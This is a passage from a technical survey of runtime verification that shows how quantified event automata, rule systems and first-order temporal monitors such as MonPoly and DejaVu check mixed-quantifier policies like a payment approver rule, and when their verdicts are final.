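Unlike a quantified variable, a free variable can change within a slice, either through an assignment or when a matching event overwrites it. This lets a QEA express the auction rule, which slicing could not. The QEA for this rule has the quantifier "for every item" and two free variables, max and new. After bid(hat, 1), max is 1. The event bid(hat, 10) sets new to 10, which satisfies the guard new > max, so the assignment max := new stores the higher bid. The next event, bid(hat, 5), fails the guard and leads to the error state.

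Free variables also offer a way to handle embedded quantifiers, which the approver rule needs because its witness can differ from one payment event to the next. *MARQ*, a 2015 paper by Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard about a monitoring tool for QEAs, takes a first step in this direction. It starts with a rule quantified "for every publisher p, there exists a subscriber s", which requires send(p, s) to lead to reply(s, p). It then deletes "there exists s" from the quantifier list and leaves s free, so the monitor doesn't have to keep an entry for each pair of p and s.

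They call the two versions equivalent, but under the 2012 definition this depends on the trace. On the trace send(p1, s1), reply(s2, p1), the reply overwrites s with s2, so the new version accepts even though s2 never received a message. The rewriting is safe if subscribers reply only to publishers who wrote to them.

For the approver rule, the corresponding step is to quantify over a and p and leave m free. Consider the trace grant(ana, A), approve(ana, p1), approve(ben, p1), pay(A, p1). Ana's approval justifies the payment. But if the automaton stores only the latest approver, Ben's name overwrites Ana's, and the automaton reports a violation because Ben has no authority over A.

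Non-determinism helps to some extent. At each approval the automaton can branch, with one run keeping the old name and another storing the new one. One of the runs then has Ana's name at the moment of payment. This is enough if each payment identifier occurs in only one "pay" event, the case in which the prefix form was already adequate. It fails on a trace like this one:

```
approve(ana, p3), approve(ben, p3), grant(ana, A), pay(A, p3),
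revoke(ana, A), grant(ben, A), pay(A, p3)
```

Both payments are legitimate, the first because of Ana's approval and the second because of Ben's. A run that stores Ana's name from her approval until the first payment cannot also store Ben's, which is required to check the second. Two free variables would be enough here, but each additional manager who approves at the start and takes over the account later would require another, so no fixed number of single-valued variables covers all traces.

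The engineer can instead store sets. Let S hold everyone who has approved p, and let G hold everyone with authority over a. Both start empty:

```
for every a and p:
    approve(m, p)    S := S ∪ {m}
    grant(m, a)      G := G ∪ {m}
    revoke(m, a)     G := G \ {m}
    pay(a, p)        stay if S ∩ G is not empty, otherwise move to "violated"
```

This expresses the embedded form correctly, because S ∩ G is the set of witnesses at the time of each payment. On T2, the set contains Ana at the first payment and Ben at the second. There are also fewer complete bindings, since their number no longer has a factor of m.

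The definition of a QEA allows this because a guard may be any function from the variables to true or false, and an assignment may be any function that gives them new values. The quantifier "there exists m" is no longer in the list because the engineer has programmed it as an intersection of two sets. With the same freedom, one could store the entire trace in a single variable and write a guard that computes any rule. The fact that a QEA can express the embedded form is therefore weak evidence of what its quantifiers can express. The engineer has to write and test a small program for the part that mixes "for every" and "there exists".

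Kassem, Falcone and Lafourcade, in *Monitoring Electronic Exams*, used quantified event automata (QEAs) to check university exams taken on tablets. Under one rule, the authority may accept an answer only if the candidate submitted it earlier. For each candidate and question, the automaton adds every submitted answer to a set and checks that each accepted answer is in the set. They had to extend the 2012 definition of QEAs so that variables could have a value before the first event, and for some reports they also needed global variables shared by all bindings. The automata in their paper have only "for every" quantifiers or none.

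They chose QEAs partly for a practical reason. They showed several specification languages to the engineers who built the exam software, and the engineers understood and accepted QEAs best.

### MarQ and its speed

MarQ, the tool that Reger and colleagues present, is written in Java and can read a recorded log or follow a running Java program. It supports "for every", "there exists" and free variables, but has no language of its own for writing QEAs, so the engineer constructs each automaton in Java code. The built-in guards and assignments cover equality and integer arithmetic, and anything else requires a new Java class. MarQ did not support some of the sets in the exam study, where Kassem and colleagues could collect the names of candidates but not combinations of candidate, question and answer.

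MarQ has a general algorithm for any number of quantified variables and faster special versions for QEAs with exactly one. Reger and colleagues tested a rule with a single "for every" on a generated valid trace of one million events about 5,000 resources, each of which a user could request, receive and give back. The basic algorithm from 2012, which has no index, took 96 seconds. Looking up each resource directly reduced this to 202 milliseconds, and removing support for non-determinism and free variables reduced it to 106 milliseconds. The approver rule has three quantified variables, so it can't use any of these special versions.

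They give a time for only one rule with mixed quantifiers, the publisher rule. On a trace of 200,000 events, MarQ needed 355 milliseconds with "there exists s" in the quantifier list and 37 milliseconds with s as a free variable. This supports their advice to remove quantified variables where possible. They report only one trace length and do not vary the number of publishers or subscribers, so the result does not show how the original version would perform with larger domains.

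In 2014 MarQ won two tracks of the first international competition for runtime verification tools, one for recorded logs and one for running Java programs. In the Java track it scored 396.51 points to JavaMOP's 396.45, and Reger and colleagues consider the two tools equally matched on those benchmarks. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) ranks MarQ as consistently among the fastest runtime monitors. But the four rules for recorded logs that Reger and colleagues discuss in detail don't mix quantifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how MarQ performs on rules that do, such as the approver rule.

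In the exam study, Kassem and colleagues checked nine rules on the logs of two real exams, using a PC with a 2.1 GHz processor. The larger exam had 233 candidates and 40,875 events, and each rule took between 310 and 757 milliseconds. The smaller one had 4,641 events, and each rule took between 214 and 389 milliseconds. They found real faults, including one that let a student change an answer after the system had accepted it. These times are again for rules without "there exists".

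A catalogue of formal-methods tools, gitmoss.fyi's *QEA* (2025), lists the QEA software as unmaintained and last updated in 2019.

### Translating QEAs into rules

A rule system stores facts, such as "Ana has authority over A", and has rules that add or remove facts when an event arrives. It rejects a trace if the final set contains a fact the engineer has marked as bad. In 2018 Reger and Rydeheard published a translation from QEAs to rule systems, implemented it in Scala, and proved that it preserves the verdict.

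The translation turns each state into several kinds of fact, one for each set of quantified variables that can have values at that point. With k quantified variables, a state can need up to 2^k kinds of fact. The QEA monitor automatically copies from the largest part, but the rules have to spell this out by checking that no larger suitable binding exists before they extend one.

Reger and Rydeheard restrict the translation to "for every", because they did not know how to include "there exists" in general. With only "for every", one binding in a non-final state is enough to reject a trace, just as one bad fact is enough in a rule system. With "there exists m", every manager must fail before the trace can be rejected. They suggest that rule systems may need explicit quantifiers, or a form of non-determinism that splits the facts into several versions, of which only one has to succeed. They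 observe that engineers rarely use "there exists" in QEAs.

Reger and Rydeheard give Candidate Selection as an example of a QEA that is very difficult to write as rules. They say an earlier rule version records all the facts and computes the answer when a special event marks the end of the trace. Havelund and Reger (2015), in *Specification of Parametric Monitors*, compared QEAs with the rule system LogFire on a collection of rules from the 2014 competition.

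The approver rule is easier, because each payment can be judged when it happens. A rule system can also test whether a fact is absent for all values of a variable, which is enough for the embedded form:

```
grant(m, a)      add Authority(m, a)
                 if Approved(m, p) is present, add Valid(m, a, p)
approve(m, p)    add Approved(m, p)
                 if Authority(m, a) is present, add Valid(m, a, p)
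revoke(m, a)     remove Authority(m, a) and every Valid(m, a, p)
pay(a, p)        if there is no Valid(m, a, p) for any m, add Fail
```

The second and fourth lines apply to every matching fact. On T1, Ana's approval creates Valid(ana, A, p1), which justifies the first payment. Ben's approval creates Valid(ben, B, p2). When p2 leaves account A, no manager has a Valid fact for A and p2, so the system adds Fail. On T2, revoking Ana's authority removes Valid(ana, A, p3), and Ben's later grant and approval create Valid(ben, A, p3) before the second payment.

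## How do first-order temporal monitors handle mixed quantifiers?

The rule system at the end of the previous section expresses the embedded form of the approver rule, but an engineer has to work out which facts each event adds and removes. A first-order temporal monitor derives these updates from the formula. It keeps tables of values, as a database does, and treats "there exists" as an ordinary table operation, so the quantifier can appear anywhere in the formula.

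### The logic

Many of these monitors use metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. "Metric" means that the temporal operators can have time limits. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, first presented the monitoring algorithm, which extends an older method for checking consistency rules in databases that change over time. With words in place of symbols, the formulas have this grammar:

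```
φ  ::=  x = y  |  x < y  |  event(x, y, ...)  |  not φ  |  φ and φ
     |  there exists x such that φ
     |  previous[I] φ  |  next[I] φ  |  φ since[I] φ  |  φ until[I] φ
```

Here I is an interval of time, such as 0 to 10 days, and leaving it out means there is no time limit. "Until" is the future counterpart of "since". The other operators are abbreviations. For example, "once φ" stands for "true since φ", and "for every x, φ" stands for "not (there exists x such that not φ)".

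Each position in an MFOTL trace has a time stamp and may contain several events. The operators work as before, except that an interval limits how far apart in time two positions may be. For example, "φ since[I] ψ" also requires the time between the position where ψ held and the current position to lie in I.

In MFOTL, quantifiers range over a fixed, infinite set of possible values, whether or not these occur in the trace. In the previous section, a QEA rejected a trace containing only request(A, p1) because no manager had appeared yet. This cannot happen in MFOTL, because the approver formula requires a manager only when there is a payment, so it is true when there is only a request.

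### The report-approval policy

The standard example of a mixed rule concerns the publication of reports. In a talk, Basin, in *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, describes a financial or research institute whose reports may contain confidential data. Before an employee publishes a report, the employee's manager must approve it, and the approval may be at most 10 days old. As a formula:

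```
always, for every e and r:
    publish_report(e, r)  →  once[0,11) ( there exists m such that
                                 manager(m, e) and approve_report(m, r) )

manager(m, e)  =  no managerend(m, e) since managerstart(m, e)
```

The interval [0,11) includes 0 but not 11, so with time stamps in whole days it allows up to 10 days. In Basin's sample log, Alice becomes Bob's manager on 1 January 2010 and approves report 248 on 9 March. Bob publishes it on 13 March, which is allowed. Charlie publishes report 234 on 3 March, but Alice doesn't approve it until ten days later. That is a violation unless another of Charlie's managers had approved the report in time.

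The policy resembles the approver rule, with the employee in place of the account and the report in place of the payment. But the approver rule has no time limit, and it tests the manager's authority at a different moment. Basin's formula puts "there exists m" inside the "once", next to the approval, so Alice has to be Bob's manager when she approves the report. If she stopped managing him on 10 March, her approval would still count on 13 March under Basin's formula, but not under the approver rule.

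Role-based access control has the same structure. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) gives the rule that a user may carry out an action on an object only if there is some role that the user holds and that permits the action. The witness is now a role instead of a person, but it again must meet two conditions at once.

Not every "there exists" in Basin's talk is of this kind. One of his banking rules requires some employee to authorize each large transaction between 2 and 20 days in advance. The employee appears in only one condition, so an engineer could drop the employee's name from the event, as with approve(p).

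### Evaluating a formula with tables

A monitor checks "for every" by looking for counterexamples. The approver rule fails if at some moment there are an account a and a payment p for which the condition is false. So the monitor negates the rule and, at each event, asks which values make the negation true:

```
pay(a, p)  and not  there exists m such that
                        once approve(m, p)
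                        and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) )
```

The variables a and p no longer have a quantifier. The answer is a table with columns a and p, where each row is a bad payment. An empty table means the monitor found no bad payments at this event.

The best-known tool of this kind is MonPoly. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, document its input language, in which the same query is one line:

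```
pay(a,p) AND NOT (EXISTS m. ((ONCE approve(m,p)) AND ((NOT revoke(m,a)) SINCE grant(m,a))))
```

MonPoly reads the formula as a tree and works from the innermost parts outward. Each connective corresponds to an operation on tables:

| Part of the formula | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| approve(m, p) | makes a table of the values in the current approval events |
| φ and ψ | joins two tables, matching rows that agree on their shared columns |
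| φ and not ψ | keeps the rows of φ that match no row of ψ |
| φ or ψ | puts the rows of two tables with the same columns together |
| there exists m | deletes the column m |
| once, since | keeps a table from one event to the next and updates it |

Only the temporal operators need memory. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous position. The monitor can therefore calculate the new table from the current event and the old table, without going back through the trace. For the approver rule it keeps two tables, Approved and Authority:

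```
approve(m, p)    Approved  := Approved ∪ {(m, p)}
grant(m, a)      Authority := Authority ∪ {(m, a)}
revoke(m, a)     Authority := Authority \ {(m, a)}
```

A time limit adds a column with the age of each row. When Alice approves report 248 on 9 March, a monitor for the report-approval policy joins her approval with the table of managers and stores a row for each employee she manages, such as (Bob, 248). On 20 March these rows are 11 days old, which is past the limit, so the monitor deletes them.

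This table needs no column for Alice, because both conditions on her apply at the moment of approval. In the approver rule, the manager may lose authority between the approval and the payment, so the monitor has to store the manager's name until the payment.

### T1 and T2 in tables

After step 5 of trace T1, both managers have a row in each table. The join matches the rows that agree on m:

| Row in Approved | Row in Authority | Row in the join |
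|---|---|---|
| (ana, p1) | (ana, A) | (ana, A, p1) |
| (ben, p2) | (ben, B) | (ben, B, p2) |

Deleting column m leaves the permitted pairs (A, p1) and (B, p2). The pair (A, p1) was already there after step 3, so the monitor accepted the payment at step 4. At step 6 the event is pay(A, p2). The pair (A, p2) is not permitted, so the monitor reports the row (A, p2). Ana's authority and Ben's approval cannot be combined to justify the payment, because their rows have different values in column m.

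On T2, in which Ben takes over the account from Ana between two payments of p3, the monitor does the same calculation twice:

- At step 3, Approved contains (ana, p3) and Authority contains (ana, A). The join is (ana, A, p3), so the pair (A, p3) is permitted.
- At step 7, Approved contains (ana, p3) and (ben, p3), but Authority contains only (ben, A). The join is (ben, A, p3), so the pair is again permitted.

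The monitor searches for a witness again at each payment, and the witness may be a different person each time. This is the embedded form of the rule, which a QEA could express only when the engineer programmed the search with sets.

The tables can also be much smaller than the list of bindings in a QEA. With 50 managers, 200 accounts and 10,000 payments, that list could reach 100 million bindings, while Authority has at most 50 × 200 = 10,000 rows. If each payment has one approver, Approved also has 10,000 rows.

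The join can still be large. If every manager had authority over every account, there would be 200 × 10,000 = 2 million permitted pairs, although the monitor needs only the one that is being paid. The engineer can avoid this by repeating the payment event inside the quantifier:

```
pay(a, p)  and not  there exists m such that
                        pay(a, p) and once approve(m, p)
                        and ( no revoke(m, a) since grant(m, a) )
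```

The meaning is unchanged, but if the monitor joins from left to right, it now starts with a single row. Basin and colleagues recommend this kind of rewriting in the MonPoly documentation because two equivalent formulas can produce intermediate tables of very different sizes.

Neither version stops Approved from growing, because no event removes an approval. A monitor for "once" without a time limit may need memory proportional to the length of the trace. A limit of 10 days, as in the report-approval policy, would let it delete old approvals.

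### A missing "there exists"

Because a table has to list its rows, MonPoly and similar monitors accept only formulas for which every intermediate table is finite. The MonPoly documentation illustrates this with a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. Its formula for the rule is:

```
always, for every r and m:  publish(r) → eventually[0,6] approve(m, r)
```

Taken literally, this requires every conceivable manager to approve every report, as universal-only slicing would. Whenever somebody publishes a report, infinitely many values of m never approve it, so the table of counterexamples is infinite and MonPoly rejects the formula. Basin and colleagues then give a version that the tool accepts:

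```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

They present it as a rewriting of the first formula, but it expresses a different rule, the one they described in English, in which one approval by anybody is enough. The check for finite tables rejected the first formula, which had the wrong quantifier. It would not catch every such mistake, because many wrong formulas have finite tables.

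### A third quantifier

Rules can alternate more than once. Suppose that a company releases documents in batches, and for every batch there must be a reviewer who approved every item in it. It isn't enough that each item has some approval. With the events item(b, i), ok(r, i) and release(b), the rule is:

```
always, for every b:
    release(b)  →  there exists r such that
                       for every i:  once item(b, i) → once ok(r, i)
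```

The outer "for every b" is again a search for counterexamples. The inner "for every i" also has to be rewritten as a "there exists" with two negations, so "reviewer r approved every item of b" becomes the equivalent "there is no item of b that r did not approve".

Suppose batch b1 contains the items i1 and i2, and batch b2 contains i3 and i4. Rita has approved i1, i2 and i3, and Sam has approved i4. The monitor pairs each reviewer with each batch and looks for missing approvals:

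| Batch | Reviewer | Items without this reviewer's approval | Did the reviewer approve everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | rita | none | yes |
| b1 | sam | i1, i2 | no |
| b2 | rita | i4 | no |
| b2 | sam | i3 | no |

In table operations, the calculation for these four pairs goes as follows:

1. Join reviewers with items and remove the rows that have an approval. This leaves (b1, sam, i1), (b1, sam, i2), (b2, rita, i4) and (b2, sam, i3).
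2. Delete the item column. The remaining pairs, (b1, sam), (b2, rita) and (b2, sam), are those in which the reviewer missed something.
3. Remove these from the list of all four pairs. Only (b1, rita) is left.
4. Delete the reviewer column, which leaves b1.

A release of b1 is therefore allowed. A release of b2 is a violation, although each of its items has an approval.

Step 1 must draw its reviewers from a finite set to keep the tables finite, and the natural choice is everyone who has approved at least one item. This doesn't change the verdict for a batch with items, because any reviewer who satisfies the rule must have approved something. For an empty batch, any reviewer satisfies the original rule, but the version with tables rejects the release if nobody has approved anything yet. The engineer may therefore want to treat empty batches separately.

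Joining every reviewer with every item can produce a large table. If the formula begins with release(b), the monitor can restrict the join to the items in the released batch.

### Sets as decision diagrams

DejaVu, a monitoring tool by Klaus Havelund and others, stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams instead of tables. It encodes each value as a string of bits. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests these bits one at a time to determine whether the value is in the set. DejaVu stores identical parts of the chart only once.

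For example, suppose the codes are 00 for Ana, 01 for Ben, 10 for Cara and 11 for Dan. The diagram for {Ana, Ben} only has to check whether the first bit is 0, while the diagram for {Ana} has to check both bits. Swapping the final yes and no answers in the diagram for {Ana} gives the diagram for everyone except Ana. This takes the same amount of space however many people there are, whereas a table would have to list everyone except Ana.

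For the approver rule, Approved becomes a diagram over the bits of m and p, and Authority becomes one over the bits of m and a. The monitor combines the two with "and", which gives a diagram that accepts a triple of manager, account and payment if both original diagrams accept their parts. To handle "there exists m", the monitor removes the bits of m one by one. It sets each bit to 0 in one copy of the diagram and to 1 in another, then joins the copies with "or". On T1, the resulting diagram over a and p accepts exactly (A, p1) and (B, p2), the same pairs as before.

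Negation never produces an infinite table here, so an engineer can use "not" and the quantifiers more freely than in MonPoly. But this method also has limitations, which Basin and colleagues explain in their retrospective. Arithmetic and comparisons have to fit into automata over bits, which generally limits formulas to addition and comparison of whole numbers. Neither DejaVu nor MonPoly-Reg, a version of MonPoly that also uses diagrams, can calculate sums or averages over events. Time and memory use also depend on the order in which the diagram tests the bits, and can be hard to predict.

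A related tool, PyDejaVu, lets an engineer write part of a rule as program code and part in first-order temporal logic. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* presents it as a way to explore the boundary between the two. The QEA version of the approver rule used sets in program code in place of the quantifier. In PyDejaVu, the engineer can write the quantifiers in the logic and use code for what the logic cannot express.

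### How fast the monitors are

The measurements come from different rules, logs and machines, so they indicate orders of magnitude but do not rank the tools.

Basin, Klaedtke and Müller tested their algorithm on artificial event streams in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (2010) and reported processing times on the order of milliseconds per event. They considered this fast enough to detect violations while a system runs. Schneider and colleagues later wrote that existing first-order monitors could process a few thousand events per second. MarQ's fastest special version was far quicker, but it handles only rules with a single quantified variable.

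In the competition of 2014, MonPoly came second among the tools for recorded logs, the track that MarQ won.

The largest test, a study with Google published in 2016, checked rules about employees' access to Google's systems, such as time limits on the use of authentication tokens. The log covered about 35,000 computers over two years and contained 26 billion events. For each rule, 1,000 computers divided the log into 10,000 parts and ran MonPoly on them, which took between 2 and 12 hours per rule. Each computer therefore processed roughly 600 to 3,600 log events per second. These rates are approximate because dividing the log can leave out events that a rule does not need and duplicate others.

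These speeds are enough to check payments at most companies, but probably not to check every memory access of a program, which is the kind of task engineers built slicing tools for.

Compiling the formula can make the monitor faster. StaticMon, a newer tool from the MonPoly group, generates a C++ program for each formula and runs faster than MonPoly on many benchmarks.

### A monitor with a proof

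A monitor with joins, negations and time limits is complicated, and a mistake in it could hide a violation. The MonPoly group found several errors in MonPoly over the years, so they wrote VeriMon, a monitor whose algorithm they proved correct. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues carried out the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, and then extracted executable code from it.

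Schneider and Traytel (2019) proved that VeriMon's output agrees with the definition of MFOTL. For the approver rule, the proof covers the join on m, the "there exists" and the updates to both tables. In *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, they describe the algorithm as a simplified variant of MonPoly's. They also ran VeriMon and other monitors on random formulas and traces, and the differences in output led them to several errors in the faster tools. An engineer can likewise use VeriMon to check a faster monitor's results on a sample of the log.

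The proof does not cover the code that VeriMon takes from MonPoly to read the formula and the log. It also assumes that the definition of MFOTL in Isabelle is the intended one. If an engineer mistakenly writes "for every m" instead of "there exists m", VeriMon will check the wrong rule.

In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues report that MonPoly and StaticMon often run faster than VeriMon. They attribute this to VeriMon's data structures, which it copies instead of changing in place, and to the layers of abstraction that made its correctness proof possible.

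### Splitting a log without losing m

Slicing handles each binding separately, which makes the work easy to divide among computers. The work of a monitor with shared tables can also be divided, even though any grant might matter for any payment. Schneider and colleagues split an event stream by its data values into smaller streams, which need not be slices in the original sense. An ordinary first-order monitor can check each one independently.

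The values that determine the split are those of the variables without a quantifier in the search for counterexamples. In the approver rule these are a and p. The computer that looks for bad payments from account A with the identifier p2 needs every event that could affect this pair. It therefore receives the following:

- pay(A, p2)
- approve(m, p2) for every manager m
- grant(m, A) and revoke(m, A) for every manager m

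An approval mentions no account, so the splitter copies it to every part that deals with the payment. It copies a grant or a revocation to every part that deals with the account. The events keep all their values, including m. With two accounts and two payments, T1 splits into four parts:

| Part | Events |
|---|---|
| A, p1 | grant(ana, A), approve(ana, p1), pay(A, p1) |
| A, p2 | grant(ana, A), approve(ben, p2), pay(A, p2) |
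| B, p1 | grant(ben, B), approve(ana, p1) |
| B, p2 | grant(ben, B), approve(ben, p2) |

The monitor for A and p1 finds Ana in both tables and accepts the payment. The monitor for A and p2 finds Ana in Authority and Ben in Approved, so its join is empty and it reports the violation. When the engineer removed m and sliced by a and p, both groups of events became "grant, approve, pay", so no monitor could distinguish them.

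Splitting by m as well would bring back the false alarm of universal-only slicing. The part for Ben, A and p1 would contain the payment but no approval, and its monitor would report a violation because Ana's events are in another part. To evaluate "there exists m", a monitor needs the events for all candidates in the same part.

In practice each part covers a group of accounts and a group of payments. The number of groups determines how many copies the splitter makes. Suppose a company has 16 computers and a log with 1,000 grants and revocations, 10,000 approvals and 10,000 payments:

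| Groups of accounts × groups of payments | Grants and revocations, with copies | Approvals, with copies | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 54,000 |
| 1 × 16 | 16,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| 16 × 1 | 1,000 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 171,000 |

Approvals are ten times as common as grants and revocations, so the company should split by payment alone to avoid copying approvals. Each computer then receives 2,250 events on average, compared with 21,000 for a single monitor. Schneider and colleagues adapted a method from parallel databases that chooses the number of groups based on how often each kind of event occurs. If these frequencies change, a later version of their system can change the split while the monitors are running by dividing and merging the tables. The system also works with DejaVu in place of MonPoly.

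Splitting the log by time instead would not help with the approver rule, because each part would need enough earlier events to evaluate "once" and "since" correctly. The report-approval policy needs only the previous 10 days of approvals, but a manager may have received authority years ago. A computer that starts in the middle of the log would therefore need either the whole earlier log or a copy of the Authority table at that point.

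*TimelyMon*, by Reese, Castro G. Silva and Traytel, splits the data within the monitor itself instead of running many copies of an ordinary monitor in parallel. It also accepts events that arrive out of order, provided that each has its correct position and time stamp. For example, if one server logs payments and another logs revocations, a network delay can make a revocation arrive after a payment that it should have blocked.

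A company can split the work of checking a mixed rule among many computers, though some events are duplicated. Ordinary slicing fails on the approver rule because it either discards the value of m or puts different managers in separate slices, so the monitor cannot check whether one person meets both conditions.

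## When can a monitor give a final verdict?

A monitor that checks a live system has seen only part of the trace, and later events may change the verdict. A bad prefix is a finite trace that breaks a rule whatever happens afterwards. A good prefix satisfies the rule whatever happens afterwards. If L is the set of infinite traces that satisfy the rule, then for a finite trace u:

```
u is a bad prefix     if no infinite trace that begins with u is in L
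u is a good prefix    if every infinite trace that begins with u is in L
```

The verdict "violated" is final exactly when the trace so far is a bad prefix, and "satisfied" is final exactly when it is a good prefix. Otherwise, the only safe answer is "unknown". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) call such monitors anticipatory because their verdicts account for all possible continuations.

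### Approvals, receipts and deadlines

Three simple payment rules behave very differently in this respect:

```
approval:   always, for every p:  pay(p) → once approve(p)
receipt:    always, for every p:  pay(p) → eventually receipt(p)
deadline:   always, for every p:  pay(p) → eventually[0,24h] receipt(p)
```

Under the approval rule, a breach is final as soon as it happens. Whether "once approve(p)" is true at the payment depends only on the events up to that point. The trace grows only at its end, so no later event can supply the missing approval.

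The receipt rule has no bad prefix, because after any finite trace the company can still issue every outstanding receipt and then stop making payments. It has no good prefix either, because the next payment may never get a receipt. A monitor could still report whether the rule is true on the trace so far, but its verdict would be "violated" after pay(p1), "satisfied" after receipt(p1), and "violated" again after pay(p2). Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, reject this kind of monitor because users cannot trust a verdict that may change.

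With a deadline, violations become final again, but only when the deadline passes. If p1 leaves the account at 9:00 on Monday, a receipt can still arrive until 9:00 on Tuesday. A monitor that gets the time only from event timestamps has to wait for the first event after the deadline to report a violation. If no event occurs until Wednesday, the alarm comes on Wednesday, unless the engineer adds a regular clock event.

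MonPoly and its relatives handle rules of the form "always φ" in which every future operator has a time limit. Basin and colleagues explain that these monitors eventually report a bad prefix whenever there is one, but not always at the earliest possible moment. They estimate from the time limits how long to wait, and may wait longer than necessary. Suppose that an engineer puts two requirements into one formula:

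```
always, for every p:  pay(p) → ( once approve(p) and eventually[0,24h] receipt(p) )
```

An unapproved payment breaks this rule immediately, but a monitor that waits for the receipt before evaluating the whole formula reports the breach a day later. Writing two separate rules avoids the delay.

The time limits in MFOTL are also constants, so a formula can't give each payment its own deadline. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a driving-simulator study, avoids this problem by calculating the deadline outside the formula and recording it in the event. For payments, the event could be pay(p, d), where d is the latest time for the receipt. The monitor then only has to compare d with the time of the receipt.

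The approver rule depends only on past events, so its violations are final too. When a first-order monitor reports the pair (A, p2) at step 6 of T1, no later grant or approval can justify that payment.

### The four verdicts of a QEA

A QEA for the approver rule also rejects T1 at step 6, but under the 2012 definition this verdict is provisional. Barringer and colleagues distinguish four verdicts: strong success, weak success, weak failure and strong failure. A strong verdict holds for every extension of the trace, while a weak one may change.

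The distinction starts with the states of the automaton. A strong failure state is a non-final state from which the automaton cannot reach any final state. A strong success state is a final state from which it can reach only final states. The quantifiers then determine which verdicts are possible:

| Quantifiers | Strong failure | Strong success |
|---|---|---|
| only "for every" | one binding is in a strong failure state | never |
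| only "there exists" | never | one binding is in a strong success state |
| both | never | never |

The auction rule has one quantifier, "for every item". After the bids 1, 10 and 5 on the hat, the automaton for the hat is in an error state that it cannot leave, so the verdict is strong failure. Strong success is impossible for this rule because someone may always offer a new item and accept a lower bid for it.

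Barringer and colleagues do not spell out why mixed rules never get a strong verdict, but Candidate Selection suggests the reason. A new value can supply a missing witness, and another new value can then be a counterexample. In the example trace from that rule, Tom belongs to the red party but has not ranked its candidate Flo. Suppose that two more events follow:

| Trace | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
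| example trace | weak failure | Tom has not ranked Flo |
| then member(tom, green) | weak success | the green party has no candidates for Tom to rank |
| then candidate(eve, green) | weak failure | Tom has not ranked Eve |

The caution is justified for this rule but excessive for the approver rule, where both known managers have permanently failed after pay(A, p2) and any new manager arrives too late.

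### A sharper test for mixed rules

The QEA monitor already stores enough information to detect that the failure is final, because the table entry for an account and payment with no manager gives the starting state for any manager who appears later.

The following test uses that entry. It is not from the papers cited, but it follows from their definition of a slice. Take a QEA with the quantifiers "for every a, for every p, there exists m" and an automaton without guards or assignments. A failure is final if the trace contains an account a and a payment p such that:

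1. for every manager m seen so far, the automaton for a, p and m is in a strong failure state, and
2. the entry for a and p alone is also in a strong failure state.

(If the automaton is non-deterministic, this must be true of all its runs.)

*Why the test is correct.* By the first condition, no manager seen so far can ever become a witness for a and p. A manager who appears later isn't named in any event so far, so the slice for a, p and that manager contains only events without a manager. These are exactly the events that produced the state of the entry for a and p, so the new manager starts in that same strong failure state and can't become a witness either. Since a and p stay in their derived domains, "for every" still requires a witness for them, and every extension of the trace fails.

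On T1, the relevant entries are:

| Entry | State after step 5 | State after step 6, pay(A, p2) |
|---|---|---|
| A, p2, ana | 2: authority only | 5: violated |
| A, p2, ben | 3: approval only | 5: violated |
| A, p2 | 1: neither (no separate entry yet) | 5: violated |

All three are in state 5 after step 6, and the automaton cannot leave that state. The verdict can therefore be strong failure.

The second condition matters for a rule such as "every request needs a manager who approves it without having declined it first". Suppose Ana and Ben, the only managers so far, both decline p1. Neither can now satisfy the rule for p1, but the company can still appoint Cara, who may approve it. The entry for p1 alone is in a state that means "requested, waiting for approval", from which the automaton can reach a final state, so the test correctly treats the failure as provisional.

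For the approver rule, the test gives a strong verdict every time the QEA rejects a trace. State 5 is the only non-final state, and only pay(a, p) leads to it. That event also moves the entry for a and p to state 5, so both conditions hold. But in Candidate Selection, every state can reach a final state, so a version of the test for its three quantifiers would never declare a failure final.

### Why no monitor can always be exact

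The sharper test works for some rules, but no algorithm can recognise every bad prefix of every first-order temporal rule. Bauer and colleagues proved this in 2013 and published a journal version, *The ins and outs of first-order runtime verification* (2015).

They separate two questions that a monitor might answer. The *word problem* is whether a formula is true on the trace as it stands. The *prefix problem* is whether the trace is a good or bad prefix. Their results compare ordinary temporal logic, which has no data, with a first-order version:

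| Logic | Word problem | Prefix problem |
|---|---|---|
| without data | solvable in time proportional to formula length times trace length, or better | PSpace-complete |
| with data and quantifiers | PSpace-complete | undecidable |

"PSpace-complete" means an algorithm exists, but all known algorithms may take exponential time on the hardest inputs. "Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer in all cases.

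The difficulty is that a trace is a bad prefix only if no continuation satisfies the rule, so the monitor has to reason about every possible continuation. The proof turns this into a known undecidable puzzle, Post's Correspondence Problem. The puzzle gives a list of pairs of strings, and the task is to choose pairs, with repetition allowed, so that joining the left strings gives the same result as joining the right strings. For example:

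```
pair 1: (1, 101)      pair 2: (10, 00)      pair 3: (011, 11)

choose 1, 3, 2, 3:    left   1 + 011 + 10 + 011  =  101110011
                      right  101 + 11 + 00 + 11  =  101110011
```

This list has a solution, but no algorithm can decide for every list whether one exists.

Under the rule "the next event carries a string that solves the puzzle", the monitor can easily check the string once the event arrives, since there are only finitely many ways to build it from the pairs. Before the event arrives, the trace is a bad prefix exactly if the puzzle has no solution. A monitor that always recognised bad prefixes could therefore decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is impossible.

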